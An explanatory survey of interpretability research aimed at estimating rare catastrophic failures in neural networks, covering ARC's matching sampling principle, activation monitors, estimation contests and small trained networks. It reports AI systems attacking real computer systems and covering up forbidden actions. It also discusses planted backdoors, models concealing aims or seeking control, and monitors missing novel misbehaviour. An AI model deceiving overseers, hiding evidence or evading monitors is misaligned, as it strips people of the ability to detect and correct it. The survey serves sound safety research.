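Vaintrob hopes to find a regularity called screening in neural networks. In some disordered materials, physicists can study one small region while replacing everything far away with a smooth average effect. If networks worked similarly, a researcher might show that a model completes a sentence using a few local circuits, and that the rest of the network affects the result only through a handful of summary quantities. Deception would then have to take place in the more complex interactions, because the simplest ones could not do the necessary reasoning. Vaintrob calls the post "half fever dream" and doesn't believe the specific model it sketches, only that something like it may be possible.

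The bridge comparison shows that people can have good reasons for confidence without a proof. But engineers design a bridge for loads they can list, with a margin of safety, whereas some users of a chatbot deliberately search for its weaknesses. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be as explicit about its limits as physics is, and they expect it to fail for some small or handcrafted networks. A network that a saboteur has altered could easily be one of these exceptions.

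The Alignment Research Center aims for something between proof and this kind of confidence. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to monitor training for structure as it forms and use that structure to better estimate the probability of rare catastrophic failures. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. Such an estimate could support a rare-event claim but not a worst-case one.

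The interpretability teams at two large AI companies have moved towards more immediate uses of their work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team reports that it has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this change with an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to see how a Claude model behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested. The simple method of adding a chosen direction to the model's activations worked better than more complex ones.

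Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms but now prioritises work likely to help with safety within 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misaligned intentions that they don't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason for the change is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked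 real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

A monitor can be useful without a complete explanation of the network. Suppose one flags 99% of conversations in which the model misbehaves and 0.1% of normal ones. If the model misbehaves in 100 of a million conversations, the monitor flags about 99 of them along with about 1,000 normal ones, so reviewers read about 11 conversations for each real case. Unlike a test before release, the monitor examines the prompts users send, including attacks that nobody thought of during testing. But the 99% is an average over the examples of misbehaviour the developer could collect, and the monitor could miss every instance of a new kind.

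## Trained networks as structure plus randomness

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, so a trained network probably keeps much of its initial randomness. Several research groups hope to separate the structure that training created from the rest of the network. That structure needs a specific explanation, such as a circuit, but they could treat the remainder statistically, like an untrained network.

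Suppose that a layer has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, and that its weights are

W_ij = G_ij + s_i u_j.

The G_ij are independent random draws with variance 2/10,000, as in the untrained layers described earlier. Training added the second term, where u is a direction of length 1 in the input space and s_i is neuron i's sensitivity to it. The s_i and u_j total 20,000 numbers, compared with 100 million weights.

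If two neurons have s_i = 3 and the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the random part gives each preactivation a variance of about 2. The structured part adds 9 and is the same for both neurons, so their correlation is about 9/11, or 0.82. Without the structure it would be around 0.01. The chance that both preactivations are more than three standard deviations above zero is about 1 in 2,500, but a calculation that ignored the shared direction would give 1 in 550,000. A researcher who knows s and u can closely estimate the correct probability without looking at any individual G_ij.

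### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

The figure of 1 in 550,000 comes from multiplying the two neurons' separate probabilities, which assumes they are independent. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano et al., 2022) treats this assumption as a reasonable default until someone points out a connection between the two quantities. Unlike a proof, the resulting estimate is always open to revision.

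Assuming independence by default can save a lot of testing. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that labels an AI's output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million, all three hold with probability 10⁻¹⁸. Observing this once by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million, although the result would be rough because each condition would occur only about once.

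One hidden correlation is enough to make the estimate far too low. Suppose that one input in ten million contains a phrase that makes all three conditions true. Each condition's probability rises only from 1 to 1.1 in a million, too small a change to detect with 3 million samples. But the probability of all three is now about 10⁻⁷, 100 billion times the estimate.

Reading the mechanism can expose such a correlation. In the logic circuit "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", where the inputs are fair coin flips, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Multiplying those two probabilities gives 1/16 as the chance that the circuit outputs true, but the right answer is 1/8 because both brackets use x₂. Anyone with the circuit diagram can see the repeated x₂ and correct the estimate without sampling any inputs.

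### The matching sampling principle

The centre judges its estimates against random sampling. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of a network's structure, a method that reasons from that structure can always do at least as well as sampling in about the same computing time.

Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ. The input has two parts, a context c (a chatbot's standing instructions, for example) and a random part x. The aim is to estimate the average output over x. Sampling 1/ε² values of x gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator G, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every ε

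E_c[ ( G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)] )² ] ≤ ε² · E_c[ Var_x M_θ(c, x) ],

and G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time for 1/ε² runs of the network.

G must also be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition yet. Roughly, it means that G's estimate must be reached by deduction, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. G must return 100/2ⁿ, because there is no structural reason to expect a 1 on any other input. If the network does always output 1, the explanation must include the reason. Winer applies the same rule to every component of a network and to anything calculated from it, so that good behavior on the tested inputs alone can't give a model a low estimate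 of harm.

An earlier version of the principle had no context c, so π could contain the correct average. In the current version, π can't depend on c. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, far too many for π to list.

Closing the loophole this way means the bound limits only the average error over random contexts. If ε is 0.01 and the variance averages 0.01, the permitted mean squared error is one in a million. G could then be wrong by 1, the largest possible error for a probability, in one context in a million, and an attacker who can choose the context would choose that one. The centre considers it too demanding to require a bound for every context. The context might itself be a complicated program, and π could not explain a program that π's author had never seen.

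Matching sampling is also too weak a standard for rare failures. If a failure has probability 10⁻⁹, the variance of a single run's outcome is also about 10⁻⁹. With a budget of 10,000 runs, the principle permits a typical error of 3 × 10⁻⁷, so an estimate of zero would meet the standard. The centre hopes that a method that matches sampling on every network will far outperform it on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

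*Competing with sampling* argues for the principle with a logic circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, although a naive calculation gives 50%. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, such a gap can't be chance, so there must be a reason for it. Perhaps different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, as in the example with x₂. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations, which is well within chance. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The 1,024 outputs are the random part, and G can compute them all.

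### Whether every regularity has an explanation

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who became the centre's executive director in 2026, says its work depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle", and Christiano thinks it very likely true because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of this kind. The second bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely.

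The centre has turned the first bet into a precise conjecture about properties that a random computation would almost never have. Under the conjecture, every computation with such a property has a short explanation that an efficient checking program accepts, while for at least 99% of random computations the program rejects every explanation. To test this on neural networks, researchers need to know what counts as a coincidence in a random network.

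Dunbar and Aaronson proposed wide random networks as a baseline in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025). They proved that such a network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a bell curve. ReLU fails this condition because its activations are never negative, so unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer, as described earlier. Subtracting ReLU's average of 0.40 from each activation brings the correlation back to zero. The tanh function already averages zero. For networks that meet the condition, an unusual pattern in the outputs calls for an explanation, but the theorem doesn't show that an explanation exists.

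A related conjecture failed in late 2026. Sampling's squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N grows without limit. The centre's researchers had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which would make it better than sampling by roughly a logarithmic factor. The finite-sum property can be stated without defining "mechanistic", so AI systems could have searched for estimators that have it. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model disproved one form of the conjecture, which makes the general form very likely false. They confirmed the result with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, but Hilton and colleagues now have less hope of replacing "mechanistic" with a simple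 formal test.

### How well researchers can handle the random part

Even networks without learned structure are hard to analyse, so the centre started with simpler random problems that also contain nothing learned. One is to find the probability that a random point lies on the positive side of each of k random planes through the origin, which is equivalent to finding how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs all zeros. For two planes, assuming independence gives 1/4, but the exact answer is 0.266 if the directions perpendicular to the planes have a correlation of 0.1. For many planes, the method adds them one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the result. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to random logic puzzles and to the permanent, a sum computed from the entries of a random matrix.

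The Alignment Research Center has a method for random networks, cumulant propagation, which beats sampling in wide, shallow networks but loses accuracy with depth. In 2026 the centre announced a contest to improve on this method, with prizes of at least $100,000 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average activation of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, limited the arithmetic each entry could use. Sampling was allowed, though the organisers expected the best possible methods to avoid it.

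In the first main phase, the networks had 32 layers of width 256, and the budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers then switched to 16 layers of width 1,024 to make cumulant propagation more competitive. This divided the ratio of depth to width by eight. If the squared error of the third-order method grows as the cube of that ratio, as Wu and colleagues' conjecture implies, it should fall by a factor of about 500. Entries for this phase closed on 17 October 2026.

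*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), which a participant compiled from public write-ups with a language model's help, reports that the gain from third-order cumulant propagation fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. A simpler method that tracked only means and variances had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Calculation helped when entrants combined it with sampling. One team compared the sampled activations at layer 6 with calculated averages and corrected the final estimate for the difference, which made the estimate about 2.4 times more efficient. The highest-ranked teams published nothing, so the census may leave out the best ideas.

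These results matter for trained networks because a method that can't handle 32 layers of pure randomness is unlikely to handle the random remainder of a deep trained network. A method for trained networks must also find the structure, which the contest does not test.

### Trained networks with at most a few hundred weights

The centre's simplest trained case is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights stay random and training adjusts only the output weights. Cumulant propagation can fail even here because it relies on higher cumulants being small. Training can combine the neurons so that their sum approximates, for example, x₁², which has variance 2 and third cumulant 8 however wide the layer is. The centre writes the sum as a polynomial in the inputs and includes the important coefficients in the explanation. By late 2025, its researchers had a way to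 supply the coefficients but were still looking for an efficient way to add up the resulting terms.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The center's researchers have spent the longest studying networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the list one number at a time and reuse the same weights at each step.

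| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | What the centre's researchers have achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full explanation |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Nearly full explanation, about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Explanation of some neurons, no competitive estimate |

For the smallest network, a few operations on the weights show that it errs on about 1 list in 13,000. Estimating the error rate this closely by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists. The researchers also counted how many bits of unexpected information their explanation used. The signs and rough sizes of the weights took 14 bits, comparisons between coefficients took 4, and the fact that two pairs of coefficients are almost equal took 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training had to put into the network. The researchers regard an explanation as complete when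 these two amounts match.

Parts of the 432-weight network, which has 16 neurons, are easy to follow. Two neurons track the largest number so far. Their activations, a and b, both start at 0. When a number x arrives, a becomes φ(a + b) and b becomes φ(x − a − b), where φ is the ReLU. For the list 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The sum a + b equals the largest number so far whenever that number is positive.

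Three more neurons use this pair to calculate the largest number with one recent entry left out. This is useful because the maximum drops only when the largest number is left out, and it drops to the second-largest number. The researchers built their own network from 22 such neurons, and it was right 99% of the time.

But this does not explain why the trained network is right 95.3% of the time. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers could not match them to neurons in their own design. Their description of the first five is also approximate, and the errors grow as they add more complicated neurons. They can't check every case, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the length of the list. Running the network on 10,000 random lists, however, measures its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. The centre would consider it a major breakthrough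 to match sampling with an estimate calculated from the weights. The estimate would be judged on its average performance over slightly altered copies of the network, so that a lucky guess doesn't count. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, an outside researcher reports calculating the accuracy exactly, but the code is private.

### Building the explanation during training

If explaining a finished network with 432 weights is this hard, starting from the finished weights of a large one looks hopeless. The Alignment Research Center instead plans to build the explanation while the network trains. It compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. In the inductive step, an algorithm would update the explanation after each change to the weights.

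The explanation might list which higher-order cumulants have become important, or it might describe a more structured distribution from which the final weights look like a random draw. For the layer at the start of this section, that distribution would have mean s_i u_j and variance 2/10,000. As training strengthened the direction u, the algorithm would adjust only s and u.

To estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the explanation, Winer's plan also requires a way to handle real inputs and a mathematical function that scores outcomes as good or bad. If the explaining algorithm takes as long as training, the total computing time doubles, which the centre considers a minor drawback. The method remains a plan, and no one has carried out the inductive step for a network in which every layer learns.

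### Which circuits are likely

Physicists study the same division between structure and randomness by asking which structures training tends to produce. Some mean-field theories of feature learning treat the trained network as a random draw from a distribution that favours small weights and a good fit to the data. Physicists can then compare how probable different circuits are.

Suppose two circuits fit the data equally well, and that before seeing any data, each weight follows a bell curve with variance 1. The probability density of a list of weights is then proportional to e^(−s/2), where s is the sum of their squares. If circuit A needs s = 20 and circuit B needs s = 30, A's density is about 150 times higher. But if there are 1,000 times as many ways to arrange B among the neurons, B is about seven times more likely overall. A mean-field calculation solves jointly for the layer's averages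 and the probability that a neuron takes on each role, as in the dynamical theory described earlier. Neurons with no special role form a random background.

A theory like this could support a typical-case claim about a training recipe, such as "99% of runs produce circuit B". Researchers could also use it to decide which circuits to look for in a particular network. The theory wouldn't show that the network contains only those circuits, and an unlikely circuit could still cause a rare failure.

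In April 2026, the organisation PrincInt held a workshop as part of a programme called Physics Inspired Ambitious Mechanistic Interpretability, which aims to provide statistical guarantees about a model's abilities and failures. Noa Rubin of the Hebrew University gave a tutorial on using mean-field theory to find the most likely circuits. Dmitry Vaintrob presented a plan to combine mean-field theory with assumptions from circuit research, such as that only a few neurons matter for a given feature. Ari Brill proposed using physical models to generate artificial data with a known hierarchy, so that researchers can check whether an interpretability tool recovers it. Most of this work consisted of research plans and early results.

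### Objections and replies

The structured part of a network may be too large to be useful. In the 10,000-neuron layer, one learned direction takes 20,000 numbers to describe, but 5,000 directions take 100 million, as many as there are weights. The Alignment Research Center's principle allows an explanation about that long, and only an algorithm has to be able to use it. The center argues that a much longer explanation should never be necessary, because an object with far more structure than its own length would be an "outrageous coincidence". But people could not check an explanation as long as the weights by reading it. They would have to trust the estimator because of its accuracy elsewhere, and that accuracy is hard to establish for failures too rare to measure.

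Another objection is that the remainder may not behave randomly. "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports this problem, because its proofs could not rule out that small unexplained terms might add up in the worst direction. An estimator that assumes independence in effect assumes that most of them cancel. The centre replies that if they don't cancel, there must be a reason, and a complete explanation would include it. This makes the idea hard to refute with any one network, since researchers can always blame a wrong estimate on missing structure. A specific method is easier to test. For instance, anyone can compare its average error with sampling's on the 432-weight network.

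A saboteur can also disguise structure as randomness. Cryptographers have proved that in some networks, no feasible test of the weights can find a planted backdoor. This doesn't contradict the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a short explanation exists, and the saboteur's secret key could be one. An algorithm that ran while the saboteur built the network could record the key, which someone who downloads only the finished model would not have. So building explanations during training may protect a developer who controls the whole process, but not a user who has to trust someone else's training.

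Ordinary training might also produce a model that conceals its aims, without any saboteur. Winer warns that studying one neuron at a time would miss this, because deception depends on how the parts interact. The estimator therefore needs to divide the calculation into simple, independent pieces, so that they can't combine to produce a bad outcome. In replies to comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano adds that the estimator would never report that a model is trying to deceive anyone. A developer would instead use it to estimate the probability that an investigation would find something badly wrong, and that probability should rise sharply when the model starts trying to take control. This would not catch a model that could hide the evidence from any investigation.
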